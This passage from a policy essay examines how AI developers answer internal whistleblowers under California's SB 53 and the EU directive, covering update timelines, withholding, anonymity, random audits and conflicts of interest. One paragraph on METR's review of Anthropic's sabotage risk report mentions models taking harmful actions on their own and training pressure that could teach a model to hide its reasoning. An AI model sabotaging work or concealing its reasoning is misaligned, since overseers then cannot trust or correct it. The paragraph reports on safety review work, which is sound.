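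Three months may also pass before the company has decided anything. Recital 58 says the reporter should then be told that the company is still working out its response and what further feedback to expect. The articles set no deadline for that feedback. They require public authorities, but not companies, to communicate the final outcome of an investigation. Recital 57 does state that the reporter should learn of the investigation's progress and outcome "in all cases", which would be a strong argument in court but would do little to persuade a stubborn employer. National laws can go further, so a developer with staff in several member states has to check each one.

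If an investigation takes six months, a reporter in California should get about six updates, but they may not include any reasons. A reporter in Europe should get an acknowledgement and one message with reasons, and may then hear nothing for the last three months. A developer with staff in both places could send every reporter monthly updates with reasons. That would be easier to run than two systems, and fairer to colleagues who report the same problem from different offices.

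When a report concerns a risk from a model already in use, the reporter should hear within days whether the company has decided to restrict the model, run a test or change nothing. Three months is too long to wait for a first substantive reply, since somebody might misuse the model in the meantime. The company can still revise its decision later.

### Why an update needs a date

A fair objection to monthly updates is that most will be empty. If an investigation stalls while a witness is on holiday, the investigator has to write that there is no news. Reporters will learn to ignore such messages, and a company that has done nothing can send them as easily as one that is working hard.

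A dated promise gives the reporter better evidence than a vague update, because an unresponsive channel is less likely to keep the promise. In the earlier model, the engineer considered a responsive channel and an unresponsive one equally likely, so she estimated *p*, the chance that a valid report leads to a fix, at 0.45. If both kinds of channel send "we are still investigating" every month, the message is no evidence of which kind she is dealing with, and *p* stays at 0.45. Suppose instead that the company promises to interview the launch team by 20 March and to tell her when it has done so. If a responsive channel keeps 90% of such promises and an unresponsive one keeps 30%, a kept promise raises the chance that the channel is responsive from 50% to 75%, and *p* rises to about 0.63. A broken promise lowers the chance to 12.5% and *p* to about 0.19, below the 0.25 she needs to report again.

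One broken promise does more damage than three unanswered reports, which left her at 0.24. A cautious company will therefore avoid giving dates, which is a good reason to require them. The rule should let the investigator move a date, as long as they tell the reporter the new date and the reason before the original date passes.

An update could then be as short as "We have read the test logs and interviewed two of the five people on the launch team. We will interview the others by 20 March and write to you by 27 March." In a bad month it might be "We made no progress, because the investigator was working on a more urgent case. Work resumes on 4 May." The second message is embarrassing to send, and a company that has to send it three times in a row may hire another investigator. The company's officers and directors, except any the report accuses, would also see the three messages in the quarterly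 reporting that SB 53 requires.

Some reporters will not want to hear from the company every month. The directive allows a public authority to skip the acknowledgement if the reporter asks it to. SB 53 has no such exception for updates, but a developer could post the updates in the channel and let the reporter turn off notifications.

### When an SB 53 report lands on OpenAI's weaker track

Since OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, someone who reports such a breach, which is what SB 53's channel is for, may be put on the track with the weaker promises. On that track, Compliance will "follow up" and tell her when the review has ended. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI says Compliance's role includes communicating outcomes "to the extent appropriate", so Compliance decides how much to tell her. An employee who reports a colleague for a fraudulent expense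 claim gets a target of two business days for the acknowledgement and an update within 30 days. It is hard to see why someone who reports a skipped weapons test should be told less about what happens next.

If OpenAI is a large frontier developer, as LawAI believes, SB 53 requires it to give a covered employee monthly updates on either track, regardless of its policy. AIWI points out that OpenAI does not commit to these updates in its policy. Even the misconduct track, the stronger of the two, guarantees only one update within 30 days and a message when the company has resolved the issue. If that takes five months, OpenAI's policy leaves out three of the monthly updates that SB 53 requires.

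OpenAI also states that its safety review is not a formal investigation, but SB 53 requires an update on the status of an investigation. A company would still have to report its actions even if it argued that it had no investigation to describe. An employee who learned that nobody was investigating her concern would also have a good reason to contact the state's attorney general. The simplest solution is for Compliance to mark every report that mentions a breach of the framework or a catastrophic danger, and to send monthly updates on all of them.

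OpenAI's policy has a similar gap in Europe. Its appendix for staff in EU countries names Compliance as the impartial body that oversees reports, but adds no deadline for feedback. The 30-day update would normally meet the three-month limit. That limit also applies to a safety concern that amounts to a breach of the AI Act, but the policy sets no deadline for feedback on such a concern.

OpenAI is willing to set deadlines for some safety matters. In September 2026 it introduced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which a model behaves in unintended ways. Any employee can flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.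 Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

These targets are for publication, and Gulf News describes no deadline for telling an employee that the company has decided not to publish the case she flagged. Describing what a model did is also easier than judging why a director approved a launch. But the company sorts cases by difficulty and sets a target for all but the hardest, which suggests that timetables can work even when safety questions vary widely. It could do the same for safety concerns. When it cannot give the reporter a date for the result, it could give a date for the next update.

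### Published promises and actual practice

Anthropic promises in its published policy to investigate promptly and to correspond with anonymous reporters, but it gives no deadline and does not promise to tell the reporter the outcome. Telling the reporter would take very little extra work. The company has committed in its safety framework to documenting its findings, so the investigator will already have written down most of what the reporter needs to know. AIWI reports that the company takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, a commercial tool, and the investigator can send the outcome the same way.

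A promise missing from the table does not prove that a company fails to inform its reporters, because staff may be told more than the published documents promise. AIWI repeatedly cautions that OpenAI may follow practices that are missing from its policy, and Anthropic keeps its rules on SB 53 and on other misconduct elsewhere. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which tabulates companies' survey answers, xAI and Anthropic both said they had unpublished policies. (Anthropic released its policy on the safety framework the following month.) The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic an average of 4.7, against 4.8 for OpenAI, even though Anthropic scored 0 for making its policy accessible.

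They are still a problem for an employee deciding whether to report. AIWI observes that staff who don't know a company's real practice can trust a channel too much or too little. They may rely on one that will never answer or avoid one that answers every report within a week. A developer that already sends monthly updates could prevent the second mistake by saying so in one sentence of its policy.

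### The nuclear regulator's letters

Developers writing a final answer to a reporter have a good model in the letters that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends to people who bring it allegations about nuclear plants. The NRC has to explain a result to someone who may strongly disagree with it, often while protecting other people.

Around February 2008, the NRC replied to a person who believed that a plant manager had lied to an NRC investigator by saying he had attended all the control room's shift handover meetings during a certain period. In an enclosure, the NRC first restated the allegation, including the specific statement the reporter thought was false, and then explained how it had resolved the concern.

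The NRC then told the reporter that its investigators had interviewed people and reviewed the access logs for the control room and the plant's protected area. The interviews and logs could not refute what was apparently the manager's account, and the NRC said it could not substantiate the claim that the manager had "willfully provided inaccurate or incomplete information".

Mentioning the access logs makes the answer more believable. An investigator who had done nothing would have to invent any records they named, and a reporter who works at the plant knows whether such logs exist and what they would show. A reporter who knew that staff often held the door open for one another could also raise the specific objection that the logs missed some people.

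The finding is also precise. It is only that the evidence did not show a deliberate falsehood, and it leaves open whether the manager attended every meeting. Developers should be equally careful to distinguish between allegations that the evidence disproves, allegations that it cannot settle, and allegations that nobody examined, because a single word such as "unsubstantiated" could describe all three.

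The NRC told the reporter that a related investigation was still under way and promised to send the results when it ended. It also gave a toll-free number for questions about the resolution, and the hours when someone would answer. It sent the letter by certified mail with a return receipt to confirm delivery. An older version of the agency's rules also refers to instructions from its commissioners on how staff should respond when people write back after the NRC has closed their allegation. A final answer ends the company's own work on a case, but the reporter may have spotted a mistake in that answer.

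Unlike the NRC, which was judging somebody else's employee, a developer judges its own managers and may be liable for what they did. A reporter therefore has more reason to doubt the developer's account, so the developer needs to give more evidence for it. The letters also don't show whether the people who received them were satisfied.

### Two answers to the missing-test report

Suppose the engineer's company has finished its investigation and sends her this message:

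> Thank you for raising your concern. We take all reports seriously. We have completed our review and taken appropriate steps, and the matter is now closed. For reasons of confidentiality, we cannot share further details.

This message would keep the promise, on OpenAI's safety track, to tell her that the review has ended. It probably falls short of SB 53, because "appropriate steps" does not identify any action, and it falls short of the directive because it gives no grounds for the company's response. A more serious problem is that the company could send the same four sentences to every reporter, whatever it had found. The engineer still doesn't know whether anybody has tested the model, and she has to decide whether to contact a regulator knowing no more than she did at the start.

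An adequate answer takes about a page:

> On 9 March you told us that you could find no result for the biological-weapons test on the model we released on 2 March, and that we might have launched it without running the test. We read the test logs from January onwards, the launch approval and our safety framework, and interviewed all five members of the launch team. We did not look at other launches. You were right that the result was missing. The team ran the test on 12 February but then trained the model further, and nobody tested the final version before the launch. The framework requires a test of the version we release, so the launch did not comply with it. The person who approved the launch knew which version the team had tested. On 13 March we tested the released model, and it stayed below the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards. On 27 March we changed our launch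 system, which now blocks approval unless the version number on every test matches the model. We will check our last four launches for the same gap by 30 April and send you the results by 8 May. We are withholding the detailed test results because they describe the model's weaknesses, and our decisions about individual members of staff because they are confidential. If you think we have missed something, you can reply through this channel, and an investigator who has not worked on the case will read your reply. You may also contact a regulator at any time.

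The engineer can check much of this herself. She can look up the test of 12 February and see whether the launch system blocks a mismatched version number. She also knows what the investigators did not examine, so if she remembers a similar gap in a launch two years ago, which their check of the last four launches would miss, she can tell them. The company withholds two things, but it names both and gives a reason for each, so she doesn't have to wonder whether it is also hiding a bad test result.

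Nothing in the answer reveals how she noticed the gap, which matters if the message ever reaches somebody who would like to identify her.

If the engineer had been mistaken, two or three sentences would have been enough, because she could open the file and check the answer herself. The company would still need to restate her concern, but it could then write, "The team tested the released version on 26 February and filed the result under the project's old name. You can find it in the folder for that project."

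An answer is hardest to write when the safety concern is about a test that no rule required, because records can't prove that the launch was wise. The company would have to explain why it thinks the earlier version's result is a good guide to the released model. It might say, for example, that the extra training used only customer-service conversations and was unlikely to teach the model any biology. It should also give the best opposing argument and say who weighed the two. The reporter may still disagree, as OpenAI warns that some will, but she can then say which step in the reasoning she rejects.

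### Cost and legal exposure

Writing these messages takes little staff time. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports a year and keeps each open for three months. If an acknowledgement takes 15 minutes, each monthly update half an hour and a final answer four hours, including a lawyer's review, the writing takes 575 hours a year, or about a third of one full-time job. These numbers are only illustrative, but they would have to be far too low before the workload mattered to a company that trains frontier models.

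Explaining to a reporter why a concern was dismissed takes up the time of safety experts, which is scarce. But an expert who has judged a concern unfounded should be able to explain why in half a page. If the expert can't, it is better for the company to find out before it closes the case.

A more serious objection is that the adequate answer adds to the company's legal exposure. It contains the sentence "the launch did not comply", which under SB 53 comes close to admitting a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. A cautious lawyer would want to delete that sentence. The test logs and the investigator's notes already contain the facts, but a clear summary is more useful to someone suing the company.

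The company could tell the engineer the facts without its conclusion. She knows what the framework requires, so once she learns that nobody tested the final version, she can draw the conclusion herself. In US law, attorney-client privilege does not extend to the underlying facts, so the company can tell her which version the team tested without revealing its lawyers' advice. AIWI has criticised OpenAI for giving no assurance that it will not use this privilege to shield discussions about reports. Shielding them could make it harder for a reporter to prove retaliation.

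Vague answers also carry legal risks. An engineer who gets the four-sentence message may take her concern to the attorney general, who will ask for the same logs and may wonder why the company did not explain them to her. A falsely reassuring answer is riskier. If the company told her that the launch had complied with the framework, knowing that it had not, it could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements and face a second penalty.

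Lawyers can reasonably ask for a short delay while the company decides whether to approach a regulator first. During the delay, the company should tell the engineer the date she will get its final answer. It should also tell her that it has tested the model, because she needs that part of the answer most.

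## What may be withheld from the reporter

In the adequate answer to the missing-test report, the company withheld the detailed test results and its decisions about individual employees. Developers have other reasons to withhold information, such as legal privilege and trade secrets. Most of these reasons apply only to a particular fact, so the company can leave that fact out and send the rest. They rarely justify refusing to say whether an investigation substantiated the report or whether anything changed.

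### Privacy and data protection

The director who approved the launch has a fair claim to privacy. The engineer can judge whether the company fixed the problem without knowing whether the director was reprimanded, was ill or had faced an earlier complaint. Witnesses deserve similar care. The company can tell the engineer that it interviewed the launch team without saying who admitted what.

Some personnel decisions affect the reporter directly. If the director is also her manager, she needs to know whether that will continue. The company can tell her that she will have a new manager from Monday without explaining why.

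Silence can also harm a director who did nothing wrong. If the team did test the released model and the company cites privacy to avoid saying so, the engineer may go on believing that the director broke the rules, and may tell her colleagues. Telling the engineer that the model was tested would better protect the director's reputation.

Data protection law justifies withholding little else. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so it doesn't stop the company from disclosing a model's version number or a change to the launch software. The company also can't withhold its record of what the engineer told it. Chapter V of the EU Whistleblower Directive requires a company that takes minutes of a reporter's call or meeting to let her check and correct them.

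Data protection law can even help expose the reporter. It generally lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them, and the director could use such a request to obtain the report and work out who wrote it. Under Recital 84 of the European Union's directive, member states should therefore restrict such rights where necessary to stop attempts to identify reporters.

### Legal privilege

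In US law, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer out of court if the purpose of the discussions was to get legal advice. When a company's lawyer interviews the engineer, the client is the company, so she can't invoke the privilege and the company can waive it without asking her.

Sharing legal advice too widely can forfeit the privilege, so a developer has good reason not to send the engineer its lawyers' memo on whether the launch broke SB 53. It can still give her the underlying facts, which the privilege doesn't cover, but this is harder if the only account of them is in the memo. The investigator can avoid this problem by summarizing the facts in a document separate from the lawyers' advice.

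AIWI wanted OpenAI to promise not to use privilege to shield discussions about reports, but OpenAI's policy contains no such promise. A blanket promise might make lawyers reluctant to give frank advice, but a narrower one could cover only who knew about the report, when they learned of it and what they did next. Those are the facts a reporter who alleges retaliation needs most, and the company could still keep its lawyers' views on its liability private.

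### Open investigations

During an investigation, a company can reasonably keep its next steps secret, because someone who knew them might delete a file or agree on a story with a colleague. Much of this risk passes once the investigators have copied the logs and interviewed the people involved, which may take only a few days. Until then, the company can still tell the engineer when she will next hear from it and whether it has tested or restricted the model.

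A prosecutor may ask the company to keep even the finding confidential. If the law allows, the company should then tell the engineer that it has to delay its answer to her, and give the date when it will review the delay.

The European Union's directive lets a public authority skip the acknowledgement if it reasonably believes that sending one would put the reporter's identity at risk. An email headed "Your report about the launch" could expose the reporter if it appeared while she was sharing her screen. A company can avoid this by posting its messages in the reporting channel instead of sending them to her work address.

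### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason not to answer an employee who already works with them. The engineer found the gap in the launch records, so the company gives away nothing valuable by telling her that the test result came from an earlier version. The reason is stronger if the reporter is a former employee or an outside contractor. Even then, the company can withhold the score and still say that the model stayed below the threshold in its safety framework.

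EU law does not treat trade secrets as a bar to reporting either. Under recital 98, people who meet the directive's conditions may disclose a trade secret when necessary to reveal a breach. Article 16 forbids the authority that receives the secret to use or disclose it beyond what the case requires.

A company has more reason to withhold details that would help somebody misuse a model. Suppose the late test shows that a series of prompts gets the model to explain how to make a pathogen. Until the company fixes the weakness, each person who knows the prompts adds to the risk, and the engineer doesn't need to know them. The company could write, "The released model failed one part of the test. We restricted access on 14 March and expect to finish a fix by 2 April." If she doubts this, a colleague she trusts who has access to the results could confirm it.

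If a developer tests models with a government, some results may be classified. The directive does not change the rules on classified information, and those rules may forbid giving the reporter even a summary. If the developer told her that classification was the reason, she could at least distinguish a legal restriction from a refusal to answer.

### Who may learn the reporter's name

The company also has to keep the reporter's identity from other people. OpenAI's promises about this depend on where she works.

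| | EU directive, Article 16 | OpenAI, main policy | OpenAI, EU appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may know her identity | Authorised staff who receive or follow up on reports | A limited number of people who need to know | Authorised personnel |
| Consent before anyone else learns it | Explicit consent | No stated rule | Explicit consent |
| Details that would give her away | Same protection as her name | Need-to-know sharing | Same protection as her name |
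| Exceptions to consent | A necessary and proportionate legal duty in an official investigation or court case | Not applicable | Disclosure required by law |
| Warning before disclosure | Yes, unless it would endanger the case | No stated rule | Yes, where the law permits |

An engineer in Dublin can therefore stop OpenAI from giving her name to the director unless the law requires it, while one in San Francisco has to trust OpenAI's view of who needs to know. AIWI points out that staff outside the EU can't tell whether they have similar protection. OpenAI already has to follow the consent rule in Europe, so moving it into the main policy would probably take little extra work.

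The appendix is also slightly looser than the directive. It allows any disclosure the law requires, whereas Article 16 limits the exception to investigations by national authorities and judicial proceedings. In practice, the directive would prevail through national law, but a reporter who reads only the policy would not know that.

AIWI's first review of Anthropic's policy does not mention a consent rule, though Anthropic has since revised the policy. An anonymous reporting tool such as NAVEX can keep a reporter's name from the company, but she still needs a rule on what people may do if they work out who she is.

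### How an anonymous channel works

An outside firm usually runs a two-way anonymous channel through a website or phone line. The engineer submits her report without her name or email address, and the system gives her a case number and a password. The investigator sees the report under that number and leaves questions in a message box. The engineer returns a few days later, logs in with the number and password, and replies. If she loses the password, nobody can safely send her a new one, because the system has no record of who she is. She has to open a new case and mention the old one.

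OpenAI says it cannot access metadata, such as the address of the computer that sent a report, that would identify someone who reports anonymously through its Integrity Line. Investigators may ask for a meeting, but the reporter can refuse. In Korea, however, OpenAI says it may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment.

Technology can't protect her from every mistake. A company that monitors its laptops may see that she visited the reporting site, and a document she uploads may contain her name in its properties. She is safer using her own device and home network, and describing a document rather than attaching it.

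The facts in a report can also identify the person who made it. Suppose 30 people may use the channel, eight of them work on biological tests, and access logs show that only two opened the folder that week, so the director has two suspects. Opening the channel to all staff removes the first clue but not the other two. Investigators can make the reporter harder to identify by rewriting the report before anyone on the launch team sees it. The director needs to know that someone has questioned whether the team tested the released version, but not that someone found an empty folder on Tuesday.

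SB 53 does not expressly bar a developer from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and LawAI thinks companies will often be able to. It also points out that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has used the channel correctly, yet has no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation if the company identifies and punishes her.

The EU directive lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but it protects anonymous reporters who are later identified, provided they meet its usual conditions. A developer can go further by forbidding attempts to identify a reporter and treating even failed attempts as misconduct.

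### When an investigation reveals the report

Even a perfectly secure channel can expose the engineer, because the director can see that an investigation has started. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game. The company (the *principal*) wants to use reports from the engineer (the *monitor*) to act against the director (the *agent*). The director can credibly threaten to retaliate against the engineer if the company intervenes.

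If the company investigates only after a report, an investigation proves to the director that somebody reported. The director can therefore threaten to retaliate if there is an investigation, and never has to carry out the threat if the engineer stays silent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the organization must weaken the link between reports and action, for example by sometimes investigating when nobody has reported anything.

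A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much blurring might be enough. Only the engineer could have reported the missing test, and an investigation is certain to fix it. As before, she values the fix at 100, would lose 200 from retaliation and loses 5 from the effort of reporting. The director loses 100 from an investigation and another 300 from retaliating, because it could lead to a lawsuit. The company investigates every reported launch and audits a random share *a* of unreported launches.

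Without a threat, the engineer reports and the director loses 100. If the director threatens to punish her after any investigation, she stays silent, because reporting would leave her 105 worse off. But the company may still pick the launch for an audit. The director can't tell whether she reported, so must either carry out the threat or show that it was a bluff. Carrying it out brings the director's loss to 400. The threat therefore benefits the director only if 400*a* is less than 100, where *a* is the chance of an audit, so *a* must be below 25%.

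| Share of unreported launches audited | Director's expected loss with a threat | Loss without a threat | Does the threat pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 10% | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| 25% | 100 | 100 | Breaks even |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | No |

Audits protect the engineer less against a director who wants revenge regardless of the consequences. Suppose the director made no threat and thought there was an even chance that the engineer would report. If the company does no audits, the director can be certain after an investigation begins that she reported. If it audits 25% of unreported launches, the director is still 80% sure, and if it audits 50%, the director is 67% sure.

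The company could also blur the link by investigating fewer reports. If it could audit only 10% of unreported launches, it would have to ignore at least six in ten reports to keep the director from benefiting from the threat. That would be absurd when a report concerns a missing weapons test. Increasing the director's loss from retaliating would be better. If the director lost 900 instead of 300, auditing 10% would be enough.

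### Using routine audits as cover

A developer may be able to audit every launch. If it has 12 launches a year, and an auditor needs 40 hours to check that the team ran each required test on the released version, the work takes 480 hours a year, or about a quarter of one full-time job. If every launch is audited, the director could not infer from an audit that anyone had reported a problem, and the audit would probably find the missing test without the engineer's help. Random audits make more sense where there are too many items to check them all, such as changes to models used only internally.

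An investigation that follows a report has to look like any other audit. If auditors normally ask for the whole launch file but this time go straight to the biological test, the launch team will guess why. The timing also has to match, and because the company can't wait months to investigate a serious report, its ordinary audits should take place soon after launch too. The company also has to run routine audits when no one has complained, or staff will eventually notice the pattern.

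An audit can't always conceal that someone made a report. If the engineer says that the director secretly owns shares in a supplier, no check of launch tests would plausibly have uncovered it. The investigator should warn the engineer before taking any step that could identify her, and ask whether she wants to go ahead. If the danger is too serious to ignore, the company may have to act even if she refuses, but it should give her time to prepare.

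### Evidence that deniability brings reports

Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, compared complaints from Brazilian municipalities before and after the government announced a random audit there. After the announcement, the likelihood of a complaint rose to three or four times its earlier average. The monthly chance of a complaint rose by about 5 percentage points in the most corrupt third of municipalities, compared with about 2 in the least corrupt third. This suggests that many of the new complaints were about real problems.

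The government chose the municipalities by lottery, so the audits probably caused the increase. It is less clear why, but Muço suggests that an audit may give people who complain some protection or make them more likely to be heard. Either effect would be useful to a developer, though a local resident complaining about a mayor is in a different position from an engineer whose director sets her pay.

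*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested deniability more directly in a phone survey at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey system randomly changed some "no" answers about harassment into complaints. A worker whose supervisor found out about her complaint could then blame the system. After correction for the false complaints, reports of physical harassment rose by 290% from a base of 1.5%, sexual harassment by 271% from 1.8%, and threatening behaviour by 45% from 9.9%.

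The team's summary, VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), adds that the survey covered 2,245 workers, all of whom received strong assurances of confidentiality. Spending extra time building trust had no clear effect by itself. Many workers evidently wanted more than a promise, so a well-written confidentiality clause may not be enough for AI developers either.

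A developer could use the same method to ask staff whether they know of a skipped safety test. Suppose the system turns 20% of "no" answers into "yes", and 30% of the recorded answers are "yes". If *s* is the share who really answered "yes", then *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.3, so *s* is 12.5%. Only about 42% of the recorded "yes" answers were originally "yes", so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that the employee reported a skipped test. For the same reason, the survey can help a developer choose which launches to audit, but it can't justify disciplining a director.

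## Who investigates, and who oversees the channel

Suppose the company tells the engineer that the team did test the released model. If the investigator works for the director who approved the launch, the engineer has little reason to trust that answer, even if it is true.

### What a conflict of interest does to an answer

The engineer is 80% sure that the launch team did not run the test. Suppose an independent investigator clears the team in 95% of cases where it ran the test and in 10% of cases where it did not. If this investigator finds no breach, her estimate falls to about 30%. Now suppose the investigator's next promotion depends on the director, and such an investigator clears the team in 70% of cases where it did not run the test. The same finding then lowers her estimate only to about 75%, so she learns almost nothing from the investigation.

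An innocent director also loses, because being cleared by a subordinate will not convince colleagues who have heard the rumour. But a finding against the investigator's interest is still believable, so if the dependent investigator concludes that the test is missing, her estimate rises to 96%.

An investigator who is independent of the accused may still have the job of defending the company. AIWI quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's best interest and don't have to pass the complaints to the government. A whistleblower lawyer leads the center, so it has its own reasons to steer people away from internal channels, but it describes the lawyers' duty correctly. Because of that duty, a lawyer investigating an engineer's concern about whether a model is safe will want to know whether the company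 can defend launching it. AIWI listed the Legal team's control of the process first among seven priority problems with OpenAI's 2024 policy.

People also defend their own earlier judgement. An expert who advised in February that the result from the earlier version was good enough will struggle, even in good faith, to conclude in March that it was not. This is probably the most common conflict at an AI developer, since few people there can judge a biological test and most of them will already have given an opinion on the launch.

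### Following the report through OpenAI and Anthropic

For each stage in how the two companies would handle the engineer's report, the table lists who could have a conflict of interest and the published rule, if any, that covers it.

| Stage | Who handles it | Possible conflict | Published safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct: receiving | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or the Integrity Line | The recipient may be the accused | The reporter can choose another recipient |
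| OpenAI, misconduct: investigating | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Investigators work for the company, some of them as its lawyers | A conflict check before assignment |
| OpenAI, misconduct: deciding | The investigator and "the appropriate manager" | The manager may have wanted the launch | None stated |
| OpenAI, safety: reviewing | Compliance and technical experts | The experts may have advised on the launch | None stated |
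| OpenAI, safety: escalating | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | The recipients may have approved the launch | Several possible recipients, but Compliance chooses |
| Anthropic: receiving | Integrity and Compliance | The team works for the company | An anonymous channel |
| Anthropic: deciding | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer may have a stake in the model | The reporter can name another leader |

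OpenAI promises to handle misconduct reports independently and to confirm that there is no conflict of interest before assigning a case. It does not say who confirms this or what counts as a conflict. An investigator who once worked for the director might pass a check that covers only current reporting lines. A simple improvement would be to ask every investigator and expert to sign a short statement about their part in the launch.

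The investigator then has to seek "alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action" with a manager. A manager has to be involved in discipline, since an investigator usually cannot fire anyone. But "outcome" could also include the finding itself, and a manager who wanted the launch could then talk the investigator out of it. OpenAI could prevent this by letting the investigator settle the finding alone and asking the manager only what to do about it. If the manager then decided to do nothing, the file would at least record that decision.

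OpenAI does not state any conflict check for safety concerns. AIWI could not tell whether the experts Compliance consults are from inside or outside the company, and the Safety Advisory Group may already have advised on the launch. OpenAI's leaders can also override the group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. If an engineer objects to a decision by senior leadership, those same leaders could therefore decide whether she is right, unless Compliance takes her objection to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

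An engineer who opened a folder she doesn't normally use and found that a test was missing might also fear that OpenAI's Security team will investigate her instead. Security is one of the teams that may investigate reports, and OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improper system access and mishandling restricted data. OpenAI could assign the missing test and her access to different investigators, and finish the investigation of the test first.

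At Anthropic, much depends on the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom AIWI identified in December 2025 as Jared Kaplan, also the company's chief science officer. Kaplan presumably understands the tests as well as anyone, but a chief science officer also has a stake in the company's models. The original policy sent reports elsewhere only if they were about the officer. The updated policy lets the reporter name another leader, so she can avoid the officer without accusing them of anything. But she has to know which leaders have a stake in the launch, and a junior engineer may not.

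Meta could have a worse version of the same problem. It told the Future of Life Institute that under the procedure it is drafting, every report about catastrophic risk or its safety framework will eventually reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. It described no exception for a report that accuses one of them. Adding an exception would take only one more sentence, which is much easier to write before the first such report arrives.

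### Inside expertise or an outside investigator

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the most independent of three descriptions of their investigators. Under that description, the people who handle reports need no approval to investigate senior management or engage outside experts. Because all four companies gave the same answer, it does not help anyone choose between them.

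OpenAI's answer to a later question makes this one look weaker, because permission to hire an outsider is of limited use to an investigator who has to ask management for the money. Asked how its investigators get technical expertise, OpenAI chose only confidential consultation with internal AI experts. It did not choose a budget for outside AI experts that needs no management approval. It gave the same pair of answers in 2026.

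An outsider can help in different ways. A hotline firm runs the software that receives reports and passes them to the company. An *ombudsperson* talks with the reporter in confidence, explains her options and may raise the matter for her. An outside investigator reads the logs, interviews people and reaches a finding. The institute gives 10 out of 10 for an "ombudsperson channel" to companies that hire an outside firm to run their reporting channel, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But OpenAI's Compliance team manages its Integrity Line, and the score doesn't take into account who judges the reports.

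Outside investigators have conflicts of interest too. A law firm that the company hires owes its duty to the company, and if it hopes for more work, it may avoid embarrassing the people who choose it. A technical evaluator depends on the developer for access to the developer's models. The conflict is smaller if a board committee appoints the outsider for a fixed term and management cannot end the contract early.

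METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what a technical outsider can achieve. METR was checking Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. When METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is doing. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have missed the problem.

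The same review shows the limits of outside work. METR could not directly verify some of the figures it received. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time of writing. Anthropic also had the right to review the text before publication, though it made no changes. The work officially began on 20 August, and the review appeared about ten weeks later, on 28 October. Investigating a single allegation should take less time than assessing a whole report, as METR did, but an outsider who has to learn how a company stores its test results will still be slower than an employee.

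For the missing test, a compliance investigator should probably run the case, with help from an engineer on another team who had no part in the launch. An outside investigator would mostly add delay, because the logs will settle most of the dispute. If the engineer who reported the missing test accuses the chief executive of ordering the team to skip it, no employee is independent enough to investigate, and a board committee should hire an outside investigator. An internal expert could still explain the logs, as long as the outside investigator chooses the questions and writes the finding.

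### What reaches the board

SB 53 requires a large developer to share the disclosures that arrive through its anonymous channel, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director whom a report accuses does not receive that report. ("Directors" here means members of the board. The director who approved the launch is an ordinary employee, and has no right to see the report under this rule.)

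This makes it harder for a compliance team to bury a report, and harder for a board to claim later that it knew nothing. But the exception removes only the accused, so a report about the chief executive still goes to the finance chief, who works for the chief executive. A company can reduce this risk by discussing such reports only with board members outside management before any other officer learns of them.

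The rule also spreads sensitive information. At a company with ten officers and eight board members, up to 18 more people may read the engineer's report, and one of them may be the launch director's boss. The board, like the launch team, should therefore get a version without details that could identify the engineer.

With quarterly reporting, a report that arrives the day after a board meeting may not reach the board for three months, by which time the model could have millions of users. OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee of a misconduct report sooner, but only if someone decides the allegations are serious enough. An automatic rule would be safer. For example, any report that accuses an officer, or alleges that a test for catastrophic risk was skipped, could go to a board committee within two days.

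According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to the quarterly reports, although it may send them anyway. Anthropic has promised its board quarterly updates on potential noncompliance. It could also send them to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already receives its Risk Reports. Anthropic says the trustees elect some of the board's members, will over time appoint a majority, and have no financial interest in the company, so they would not lose money if a launch were delayed.

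A board would learn much more from the age of the oldest open case and a list of cases in which a manager rejected the investigator's advice than from the number of reports received and closed. Board members should also be able to speak to the head of compliance without the chief executive present. If the chief executive can fire the head of compliance, or set that person's bonus, without the committee's consent, the updates to the board will probably become more positive over time.

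### Appeals

AIWI found no appeal procedure in OpenAI's policy and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with an outcome. OpenAI warns staff that it may not resolve every safety concern to their complete satisfaction. That is fair, but a reporter may have a stronger reason to object than disappointment, such as that the investigator read the logs for the wrong model.

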